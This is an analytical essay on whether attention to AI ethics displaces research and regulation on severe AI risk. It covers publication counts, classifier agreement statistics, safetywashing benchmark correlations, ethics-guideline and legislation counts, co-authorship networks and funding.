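The total in the last row is an estimate from the Research Almanac's AI safety page, which lists 11,829 articles with US authors, or 21% of the total. The Almanac's figures for AI as a whole imply about 1.85 million articles over the same years, of which about 3% are on safety.

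These rows are not a reliable time series. The US share implies about 13,500 articles with US authors for 2018–2023 but only 11,829 for 2019–2024, even though US output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The drop is more likely to come from a change in ETO's data than from a decline in US research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improvements to its records of where authors work.

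A count that puts fairness and severe-risk papers in one "AI safety" category cannot test whether ethics displaces risk research, even if the count is perfectly accurate. Suppose the category contains 100 papers of each kind. If 50 researchers who each write one paper switch from risk to fairness, the total is still 200. If fairness then grows by another 100 papers, the total rises to 300, and "AI safety" appears to have grown by half even though research on severe risk has fallen by half. Comparing the total with a separate count of ethics papers would be even more misleading, because the same fairness papers would raise both.

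Other labels cause the same problem. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* found 29,858 articles in 18 groups of research on "trustworthy AI" over five years, and compared this very roughly with the 30,000 on AI safety. The definitions overlap, so many of the articles may be in both counts, and the similar totals don't show that these are two separate fields of equal size.

### Keywords and language models

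The simplest way to sort thousands of papers automatically is to search for keywords, but some keywords have more than one meaning. "Alignment" can mean giving an AI system human values or lining up two medical scans, and "bias" can mean a social injustice or a statistical error.

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, dated 2020 to 2025, for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. Some of the safety terms, such as "testing" and "validation", could appear in almost any machine-learning paper. They tested the lists on 225 papers whose subject they already knew. The safety list found 91% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41%. The ethics list found 80% of the ethics papers, with a false-positive rate of 56%. The safety and ethics papers in this test came from the same surveys as the keywords, so the lists probably miss more papers in normal use.

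The keyword search left 11,831 papers. A language model then read each title and abstract and kept the 6,442 whose main topic was ethics or safety. This step removes false matches but can't recover papers that the keywords missed. The keywords missed ethics papers at about twice the rate of safety papers.

Roytburg and Miller then used the keywords again to divide the fields, scoring each paper by its safety matches divided by all its matches. A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything between is mixed. For example, a paper on deceptive AI that uses three safety terms and one ethics term, "misinformation", scores 0.75 and is classed as mixed, as 609 papers were. "AI governance" is on the ethics list, so a paper that uses the term to discuss governing catastrophic risks is scored closer to ethics, whatever its author intended.

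ETO trained a classifier instead. ETO's *Documentation* for its collection of articles says that staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and wrote 83 rules of thumb for recognising safety research. Some of these rules use the year of publication. If the classifier learned that recent articles are more likely to be about safety, some of the reported growth comes from the classifier rather than from a change in research.

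When ETO tested the classifier on hand-labelled articles, 73.1% of those it called safety really were (its precision), and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles in the test (its recall). At those rates, about 15,000 of the 56,000 articles don't belong in the total, and about 10,000 that do are missing. The errors partly cancel, but the real precision is probably lower, because ETO chose the hand-labelled articles partly from safety-related conferences and workshops, and safety is rare in AI research as a whole. If the classifier wrongly picked out 1% of the other 1.8 million AI articles, it would add 18,000 false ones.

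A language model can use context when it classifies papers, but its labels still depend on the definition researchers give it. If it misses the same proportion of safety papers every year, the safety totals are too low but their growth rate is right. If it labels an ethics paper as safety, the ethics total falls by one and the safety total rises by one, exactly as if a safety paper had displaced an ethics paper.

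### Agreement beyond chance

To check labels, researchers often have a second person or model label some of the papers again. The proportion on which the two agree can be misleading, because two labellers who both say "yes" nearly all the time will usually agree even if neither reads the papers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the labellers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

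When Silva and Oduro's two models classified ethics or safety as either central to a paper or only a side note, their labels matched on 85% of papers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. The first model labeled 77% of the papers "central", and the published figures imply that the second did so for about 91%. Random labels at those rates would match on about 72% of papers, with both "central" on about 70% and both "side note" on about 2%. The actual agreement was 13 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 28, which gives the kappa of 0.46.

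The same two models also agreed 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentions harm to people, but kappa for that question was 0.70. The answers were more evenly split, so chance agreement was only about 50%.

Kappa can understate agreement when one label is very common. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.79 for the first judgment. Silva and Oduro's totals are therefore probably more reliable than a kappa of 0.46 suggests, though the first judgment is still the weakest of their labels. If the second model had made the decision, about 1,200 more papers would have stayed in the study.

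High agreement between labellers doesn't settle which definition to use. Roytburg and Miller's two human labellers reached a kappa of 0.925 when they checked the language model's decisions, yet Silva and Oduro put most of the papers that team had classed as safety in other categories. Each team applied its own definition fairly consistently. ETO's labels were less consistent. A second group of researchers relabelled 256 articles and disagreed with the first labels on one in four.

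### What the counts leave out

Most of the research left out of these counts is left out because of where it appeared. Leaving out a kind of publication matters more if one field relies on it more than the other does.

| Missing source | Counts that leave it out | Field that probably loses more |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | Silva and Oduro; Roytburg and Miller | Risk |
| Forum and blog posts | All | Risk |
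| Company reports and unpublished research | All, at least in part | Risk |
| Workshop papers | Silva and Oduro | Unclear |
| Journals and books | Silva and Oduro; Roytburg and Miller | Ethics |
| Work in other languages | ETO | Unclear, perhaps ethics |

Roytburg and Miller leave out preprints because they haven't been peer reviewed and because many later appear at a conference, so they would be counted twice. These are sensible reasons, but leaving out preprints lowers the count of risk research more than that of ethics research, which is why Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included them.

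Silva and Oduro also exclude the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models, and researchers write them for both social bias and dangerous capabilities. Excluding these tracks may be one reason Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities.

Leaving out journals and books lowers the count for ethics more than the count for AI risk, because legal scholars, philosophers and social scientists often publish there. A count restricted to computer-science conferences would include a paper on a fairness algorithm but omit a lawyer's book on discrimination by algorithms.

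ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac explains that the Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese publication data has become hard to obtain. Technical researchers around the world often publish in English, while work on national law and public services is more likely to be in the local language. The Almanac may therefore miss more ethics research than risk research, though none of these counts can confirm that. ETO also warns that companies and armed forces may never write up some of their research.

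A source that misses the same share of a field's papers every year understates the field's size but not its trend. But the share changes when researchers change where they publish. Suppose risk researchers write 100 papers every year, and send 5 to conferences in 2020 and 30 in 2025. A conference count would show sixfold growth in a field that had not grown. Some safety researchers probably did move from forums and preprints to large conferences as AI safety became respectable there, though the recorded rise in safety papers is too large and widespread for this to be the whole explanation.

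### The fixed-sum error

When a count reports ethics and safety papers as shares of their combined total, growth in one field looks like a loss for the other. If researchers publish 10 papers in each field one year, then 20 on ethics and 10 on safety the next, safety's share falls from 50% to 33% even though the number of safety papers stays the same.

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Safety's share of the two |
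|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Ethics doubles, safety stays the same | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Ethics doubles, safety grows by half | 20 | 15 | 43% |
| Both shrink | 5 | 8 | 62% |

Safety's share falls in the third row even though it gains five papers, and rises in the last row even though it loses two. Because the two shares add up to 100%, one always falls by exactly as much as the other rises, so a graph of them would seem to show competition even between unrelated fields.

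Dividing by all AI papers largely avoids the error. If the first year's 20 papers were part of 1,000 on AI, and ten more ethics papers raised the total to 1,010, safety's share would fall only from 1.00% to 0.99%. Silva and Oduro report their trends this way. But the total also depends on what counts as an AI paper. In a 2023 report for CSET, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham compared several ways of identifying AI papers and found that the choice of method changed the results.

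Safety research in the second row might still have been held back, if it would otherwise have grown to 15 papers, but the fall in its share isn't evidence of that.

### Late papers and unequal papers

Data for the most recent years are usually incomplete. Roytburg and Miller describe their data as running to 2025, but they left out that year's ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, because their index did not yet include them. In Silva and Oduro's study of ten conferences, these two published 43% of the 2025 papers. Nearly all safety papers appear at general conferences like these, so leaving them out makes recent growth in safety research look smaller than it was. ETO's 2026 update stops at 2024.

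Counts also date papers differently. ETO uses the earliest year it finds for any version of an article, often the year of the preprint, while conference counts use the year of the conference. A paper posted as a preprint in November 2023 and presented in July 2024 can therefore count toward 2023 in ETO's data and 2024 in a conference count. Someone comparing an ETO figure for safety with a conference figure for ethics could mistake this difference in dating for one field leading the other.

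Counting articles also gives a minor variation on a known method the same weight as a discovery that redirects the field. Citations are one rough way to tell them apart. In ETO's data for 2018–2023, the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. In the Almanac's figures for 2019–2024, output grew by 1,481% in India and 66% in the United States, but Indian articles average 13 citations and US articles 48. Recent articles have had less time to collect citations, which explains part of that difference. Even so, fast growth in the number of articles may overstate growth in influential research.

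A steady count of safety papers doesn't rule out displacement, because the number might stay the same even if the best safety researchers moved to ethics and weaker ones took their places.

### Capability research under a safety label

The number of safety papers can also rise because researchers relabel work they would have done anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in AI capability as progress in safety. They asked whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable.

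They first gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score. They took the models' results on a dozen general tests of knowledge, language, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of results on which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. Some of their results follow.

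| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on oversight) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
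| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

General capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four tests in the table measure capability about as well as tests designed for it. Ren and colleagues found this was true of around half of the safety benchmarks. The bias benchmarks mostly did not track capability.

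They give three reasons why capability research gets called safety research. People assume that anything a safety team produces is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. The first reason is more likely to affect Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection than most, because they drew part of it from a list of safety labs and researchers.

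One of the better defences of the crowding-out view against the publication counts is that much of the growth in safety papers may be capability research under a new name. If so, research on severe risk may have grown slowly, or even shrunk, while the total rose. Silva and Oduro's topics give a rough idea of how much this relabelling could affect the counts. Alignment training and scalable oversight, two areas where Ren and colleagues found high correlations, account for 511 of the 2,182 safety papers. Removing all of them would leave 77% of the total. Interpretability, the largest topic, is harder to assess because Ren and colleagues did not test it.

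Removing all 511 would also be too harsh, because a benchmark that tracks capability across models can still be useful for comparing two safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues cite the Brier score, which rewards a model for being confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. The score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but when the model is held fixed, it may well isolate how good the confidence estimates are. They add, however, that researchers often ignore rules about how to use a benchmark, such as holding the model fixed.

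Another objection is about the statistic. The user nostalgebraist, commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), a forum post about the paper, asked what the paper meant by the "slope" of a benchmark and how it related to the correlation. The distinction matters because a correlation between rankings ignores the size of the differences. If every model scored between 50% and 52% on a safety test, in perfect order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but making models more capable would barely improve the score. Nearly all of the possible progress would have to come from safety research.

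Later work found that the answer can depend on how researchers score a single benchmark. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The official R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, compared with only 0.16 for the proportion of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would also have received a higher official score than five of the 21 models with usable results.

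Small samples were also misleading. The correlation that ended at 0.16 had been 0.85 with nine models. Ren and colleagues' exact figures come from only 26 models, so they warrant caution, though many of their correlations are so strong that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Some newer benchmarks seem less open to safetywashing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 of them and describes early evidence from several that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. A company can't improve its score on these tests just by building a more capable model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies a method like Ren and colleagues' beyond safety, to academic claims about what AI can do.

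Researchers can also relabel their work from safety to ethics, or the reverse. Suppose a funder starts an ethics programme, and someone who studies the inner workings of language models describes their next paper as research on transparency instead of interpretability. A count based on abstracts would show one more ethics paper and one fewer safety paper, which looks like a displacement rate of 1, although the work is the same. To detect this, a study would have to compare the paper's full text with the researcher's earlier papers.

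## What counts of guidelines, laws and company policies show

Even if attention to AI ethics doesn't reduce research on AI risk, it could weaken the rules meant to prevent a catastrophe. A government that has just endorsed a list of ethical principles may see no need to pass a law. Several teams have counted how many guidance documents cover each subject, and some have also checked how many propose binding rules.

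### Three counts of ethics guidelines

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and charities published many ethics guidelines for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84. No database of guidelines existed, so they checked four web pages that listed some, searched Google for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", followed references and added new documents until April 2019.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, searched academic databases and Google but kept only 21 guidelines that he considered important internationally. He left out most national and company documents but included well-known ones such as Google's. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, began with two public lists of 167 and 90 documents, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more. They collected 200 documents from 37 countries and sorted the contents into 17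 principles.

| | Jobin and colleagues | Hagendorff | Corrêa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 84 | 21 | 200 |
| Leading principles | Transparency (87%), justice and fairness (81%) | Privacy, accountability and fairness (81% each) | Transparency |
| Share with a safety principle | 71% | 71% | 78% |
| Share proposing binding rules | No count | No count | 4.5% |
| Share on long-term risk | No count | None, according to Hagendorff | About 2% on this alone, 52% on this and present problems |

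The journal version of Hagendorff's paper covers 22 guidelines. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* gives the paper's figures as 82% each for privacy and fairness and 77% for accountability, so the ranking barely changes.

The safety principles cover much besides AI risk. Jobin and colleagues call the principle non-maleficence, or avoiding harm. In the guidelines, harm usually meant discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury, though some also covered cyberwarfare and malicious hacking.

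A guideline can endorse both fairness and safety, so these percentages can't show one principle displacing another. In Jobin and colleagues' collection of 84 documents, 68 endorsed justice and fairness and 60 endorsed non-maleficence, so at least 44 must have endorsed both.

Very few of the guidelines were law. Corrêa and colleagues found that 98% of their documents proposed non-binding guidance and 4.5%, or nine documents, proposed binding rules, with some proposing both. Only governments can make binding law, but even among government documents, fewer than one in five proposed binding rules. Nine is an upper limit on the number with legal force, because the study recorded what kind of rule each document proposed, whether or not the rule was in force. Jobin and colleagues described their collection as "soft law", and Hagendorff complained that ethics has no means of enforcing its demands,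 so neither would have found many binding rules.

Corrêa and colleagues lament the low attention to long-term impacts, which they put at 1.5% of documents in one place and 2% in another. That is roughly three documents, all focused mainly on future dangers such as misaligned or superintelligent AI. But another 52% covered both present and long-term problems. That group includes documents on job losses, autonomous weapons and the environment as well as extinction, so the share that mentioned catastrophe could be anywhere from 2% to just over half.

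Hagendorff wrote that none of the guidelines he reviewed discussed existential threats. That can't be right, because his sample included the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles, one of which calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks. It also included OpenAI's charter, which is largely about developing highly capable AI safely. He generally counted an issue only if a guideline gave it at least a paragraph, but that probably doesn't explain the omission, because he waived the rule for very short guidelines and these two have only 646 and 441 words.

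Still, he was right that the subject was rare. He suggested that most drafters had a technical background and that "real" experts thought strong AI "rather absurd". If so, the drafters left out extinction because they didn't believe in it, and would have done so even if they had written nothing about fairness.

### What governance documents cover now

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) summarises the largest current count, an April 2026 update by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET. The update covers more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, bills, standards and policies on AI.

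A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated how well each document covers each of 24 risks. The researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET. A document gets a 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, a 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and a 3 if it sets out clear measures, usually in a paragraph or more.

The best-covered risks include security weaknesses in AI systems, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered are the welfare of AI systems, interactions between many AI agents, the devaluing of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. "Governance failure" also ranked near the top, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* tells readers to disregard that result because the model couldn't identify the category reliably enough. The model also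 tends to label a risk as covered wherever a document uses governance language.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact numbers for the 684 US federal documents in the archive whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Some of its results follow.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
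|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 (24%) | 72 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 (12%) | 32 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
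| Interactions between AI agents | 9 (1%) | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

More federal documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, but almost the same number cover each in detail. If we include related categories, we can't tell whether severe risk or unfairness appears in more documents. Between 87 and 171 documents mention discrimination or unequal performance, and between 123 and 161 mention dangerous capabilities or AI pursuing its own goals, depending on how much the categories overlap. Few documents mention AI pursuing its own goals.

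ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them from the annual defence acts. Security was the most common risk-related subject, followed by reliability and safety. Security's high ranking doesn't mean that Congress is worried about losing control of AI, and a law on "safety" might be about military vehicles that must work without GPS. Some laws are closer to AI risk, such as one that requires a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI. Most of the laws commission studies, fund programmes or bring people together, and very few set requirements that an AI system must meet.

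The archive's bias towards the United States affects all of these results. The MIT researchers warn that most of the documents are American and caution against treating the patterns as representative of the rest of the world. *Introducing AGORA*, the archive's founding paper, describes its coverage of recent US federal law as especially thorough.

Another bias makes AI ethics look smaller than it is. ETO deliberately leaves general laws, including civil rights law, out of the archive. A US employer that uses software to reject applicants because of their race breaks a law that doesn't mention AI. General laws also apply to some severe risks, such as the use of AI to build a biological weapon, but probably not to an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

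### Why document counts mislead

Microsoft's list of AI principles was 75 words long when Hagendorff measured it. The first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the engineering association IEEE, had 108,092 words. Hagendorff counted each as one guideline, and counted an earlier draft of the IEEE document as another. A count that includes statutes gives Microsoft's list the same weight as the EU's AI Act, which allows large fines.

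AGORA has the opposite problem, because it often lists separate sections of one law as separate documents. A defence act with ten short sections on AI can add ten documents to the count, while a law devoted to catastrophic risk adds one. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow document and a major executive action count equally in their totals.

The archive also contains many bills that never became law. The MIT researchers classify the vast majority of the documents as "hard law" (legally binding obligations), but according to MIT AI Risk Initiative figures, only 43% of these are enacted and 46% are defunct. A failed bill shows a politician was interested in a subject, but it doesn't protect anyone.

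Corrêa and colleagues' collection is 98% soft law, and AGORA's archive, from a few years later, is mostly hard law. Governments have passed more laws in that time, but most of the difference arises because Corrêa and colleagues searched for principles and guidelines, while AGORA's staff mainly collect American legislation.

Counts can even fall as the rules get stricter. Suppose ten companies each publish a voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, and a government then replaces them all with one enforceable law. The number of documents drops from ten to one, although the companies now face more serious consequences for breaking the rules. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a forum post, similarly criticizes the best-known indexes of AI policy for measuring how much governance there is rather than how good it is.

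### Ethics washing

If AI ethics has displaced anything that would reduce severe risk, it is more likely to have displaced regulation than research. A company can respond to public anger with a promise, and if the promise calms the public, the legislature may never pass a law in response. Critics call this ethics washing. Jobin and colleagues cite Ben Wagner, whose 2018 chapter on the subject describes ethics as "an escape from regulation".

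Hagendorff argues that companies use ethics guidelines to suggest to legislators that self-regulation is enough and specific laws are unnecessary. Companies can also point to their membership of bodies such as the Partnership on AI, an association founded by large technology firms, whenever someone questions their commitment. He says that even when Google called for more concrete laws, its demands remained vague.

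He supports this with evidence that guidelines do little by themselves. In one experiment, researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven scenarios involving ethical decisions. Only some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Seeing it made no statistically significant difference to their answers in any scenario.

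The experiment shows that a code can fail to influence engineers, but ethics washing also requires the code to influence legislators. Hagendorff gives no example of a legislature dropping a law because of a guideline. Without one, it is hard to tell whether companies' guidelines prevented laws or no law was likely anyway.

Elizabeth Seger, whom Corrêa and colleagues cite, defends principles as a useful starting point for regulation. She sees them as an early stage of lawmaking, in which a society works out what it wants the rules to achieve. The timing fits her account. The number of guidelines in Corrêa and colleagues' collection peaked in 2018, and the number of AI bills passed into law each year rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) likewise describes soft law as dominant at first. But more AI bills, say 30, might have become law in 2021 if companies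 had made no promises.

Comparing countries gives mixed results. If guidelines replace laws, countries with many guidelines should have few binding rules. Britain, Germany and Canada together produced 55 of the documents Corrêa and colleagues studied, including six of the nine that proposed binding rules, which suggests that guidelines and laws go together. The United States produced 58 documents, but apparently only one of the nine. That fits ethics washing better, since the United States also has the largest AI companies. Nine documents are too few to decide between the two explanations, and American federal law is slow to develop on many subjects unrelated to ethics guidelines.

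Even if ethics washing worked, it might not have harmed work on AI risk much. The laws that critics wanted in 2018 and 2019 were mostly about privacy, discrimination and automated decisions. A company that prevented a discrimination law by publishing fairness principles would have damaged AI ethics itself. Work on AI risk would also have suffered only if that law would have helped with severe risk, for instance by creating a regulator that could later inspect dangerous models. This is plausible, but it requires a much longer chain of events than the original argument.

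### From voluntary frameworks to law

Company policies offer one test of whether ethics principles made risk policies seem unnecessary. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all had a charter or a set of principles by 2018, and all three later published frameworks for severe risks: OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Microsoft in February 2025. Facebook had no systematic AI guidelines when Hagendorff was writing. If ethics principles delayed risk policies, Facebook should have been among the first to adopt one, but as Meta it published its framework only in February 2025.

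Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. The company was founded in 2021 and had no ethics principles from the 2018 boom, so it fits the ethics washing argument a little better, but its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety concerns. These few companies also differ in too many other ways to support a firm conclusion. At most, they show that adopting ethics principles doesn't prevent a company from adopting a risk policy later.

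Laws followed a similar order in Europe. A European Commission expert group published voluntary ethics guidelines in 2019, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. After the release of ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023, legislators added a requirement that developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act entered into force with this requirement in August 2024.

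In the United States, the states legislated first. Colorado passed a law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. California passed a law on catastrophic risk in September 2025, and New York's governor signed another in December. The California and New York laws require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Colorado's law didn't stop the other two states from acting, but the laws came from different legislatures, so they weren't competing for the same legislators' time.

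The closest thing to a case of displacement is Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of an earlier California bill on catastrophic risk. He objected in his veto message that the bill picked out models by their cost and size, without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. These are the usual concerns of AI ethics, and Newsom used them to reject a bill on severe risk. However, technology companies had also lobbied hard against the bill, and Newsom signed the 2025 law. The ethics argument may therefore have delayed and weakened the law, or Newsom may have used it to justify a veto he would have issued anyway.

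The state laws also suggest that voluntary risk policies can affect regulation. California's law requires companies to publish and follow frameworks they write themselves. Without the voluntary policies, legislators might have had no model for a law, or they might have set stricter limits of their own. In the second case, the companies' own risk policies, rather than AI ethics, displaced some regulation of AI risk.

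*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, another forum post, points out that company frameworks are strong on technical safety, which also helps companies keep deploying larger models, but ignore risks that the companies themselves contribute to, such as market concentration and job losses. Their strength on technical safety makes it seem, wrongly, that they cover all the risks. Ethics washing is supposed to mislead people in much the same way, but with documents about ethics instead of safety.

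### When governments cut one field

If ethics and AI risk compete for room in a government's programme, cutting one should help the other. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit when it changed its name in 2025, with no obvious gain for research on loss of control. The government also announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child abuse images. If the change of remit moved any effort, some of it probably went to work on crime.

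In the United States, both fields lost federal support at first. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had directed agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

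The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 reduced support for AI ethics and increased it for work on AI risk, at least on paper. It directed the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. It also called for research on interpretability, control and robustness, and for tests of whether advanced models threaten national security.

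This is what we would expect if attention to ethics crowded out work on risk, but the cut to ethics probably didn't cause the gain for risk work. Deleting a reference to diversity from a guide frees almost no money or staff. The administration disliked diversity programmes and cared about national security, so it would probably have supported tests for weapons risks even if the guide had still mentioned diversity.

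Both fields then faced pressure over state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, and he singled out Colorado's in the order. By May 2026 the department had moved to intervene in a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against that law, according to *Daily Briefing* (2026), a news digest. But the order applied to state AI laws in general, so California's law on catastrophic risk could also become a target.

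The EU also postponed some of its rules on present harms. *Daily Briefing* reports that under a deal reached in May 2026, duties for high-risk uses of AI, which include hiring and credit scoring, will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. The deal also adds a ban on AI-generated intimate images made without consent, which takes effect in December 2026. No new duties on catastrophic risk replaced the postponed ones.

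None of these governments cut work on AI risk to make room for ethics. When they cut ethics work, work on AI risk sometimes gained a little, mostly where it overlapped with national security. These cases can't show what happens when a government expands its ethics work, because none of these governments did so significantly.

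## Whether the two fields draw on the same people, money and attention

Growth in AI ethics can take resources from AI risk research only if both fields use the same ones. When governments cut ethics work, risk work gained little, perhaps because the fields had never shared many resources.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller built a network of authors from the conference papers they had sorted by keyword. They linked any two people who had written a paper together, and treated the link as closer if the pair had written several. They left out everyone with only one paper in the collection, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. This reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564.

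In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between two people in the same field, compared with about 51% if people had picked co-authors without regard to field. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics researchers had 68.2%.

The gap between 83% and 51% overstates how much researchers prefer their own field. An author's label comes from the author's papers, and co-authors have at least one paper in common. If two people have each written two papers, one of them together, the shared paper is half of each person's record, so they will often get the same label even if they met by accident. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, which doesn't correct for this.

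Roytburg and Miller also classed 27% of the authors in the network as pure safety, 22% as pure ethics and 51% as mixed, meaning that their papers used terms from both keyword lists. The 83.1% can't refer to collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field, as they say it does, because that figure would be 100%. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, since its terms would have made at least one of them mixed.

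Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned mixed authors to one field or the other, probably the one they leaned towards. The percentages fit this reading. With only two groups, 73.5% and 68.2% imply about 2.77 safety collaborations and 2.14 ethics collaborations for every one that crosses between fields, so 4.91 of every 5.91 collaborations, or 83.1%, stay within a field. People in the network therefore mostly write with others who lean the same way, and about half of them have some connection to both fields.

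"Mixed" is a loose label. It covers both a safety researcher who once wrote about misinformation and someone who divides a career evenly between the fields. Authors with more papers also have more chances to use a term from each list, and only about 9% of those with a single paper were mixed. If authors with two papers had drawn both at random from the collection, about 59% would have been mixed, and the figure would be higher for those with three or more. The actual figure was 51%, so authors do specialise. The proportion who could work equally well in either field is probably far below half.

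### How far apart the fields are

Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps from one author to another, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two.

| Pairs connected within | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They stress that only 16.9% of pairs made up of one ethics and one safety researcher are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% if field labels were assigned at random. But the share is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers are poorly connected to both fields, perhaps because they come from more disciplines and write in smaller teams, so a divide between the fields explains only part of the gap. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for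 pairs within a field is no longer statistically significant.

The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection between the fields is fragile. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with ethics and safety, because popular co-authors lie on most of the paths in any network like this one.

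### Switching fields and choosing one

The remaining division between the two fields makes researchers less likely to switch directly from one to the other. A fairness researcher who moves to misalignment has to find new collaborators, learn a new literature and build a reputation at different conferences. New grants for research on fair lending probably won't persuade many established safety researchers to move the other way. Researchers who already publish in both fields are the exception, since they can write their next paper for either one without changing much else.

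The co-authorship network cannot show whether ethics draws newcomers away from risk research. A student who chooses fairness in the first year of a doctorate will appear in it as an ethics author with ethics co-authors, whether the alternative was misalignment or an unrelated subject such as contract law. Even if ethics had attracted every student who would otherwise have gone into risk research, the two fields could look just as separate as they do now. The network also omits most newcomers, because Roytburg and Miller excluded authors with only one paper, who made up 78% of the total and included nearly everyone who had just started.

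### Who pays for each field

Private money for risk research comes largely from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The forum post *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017.

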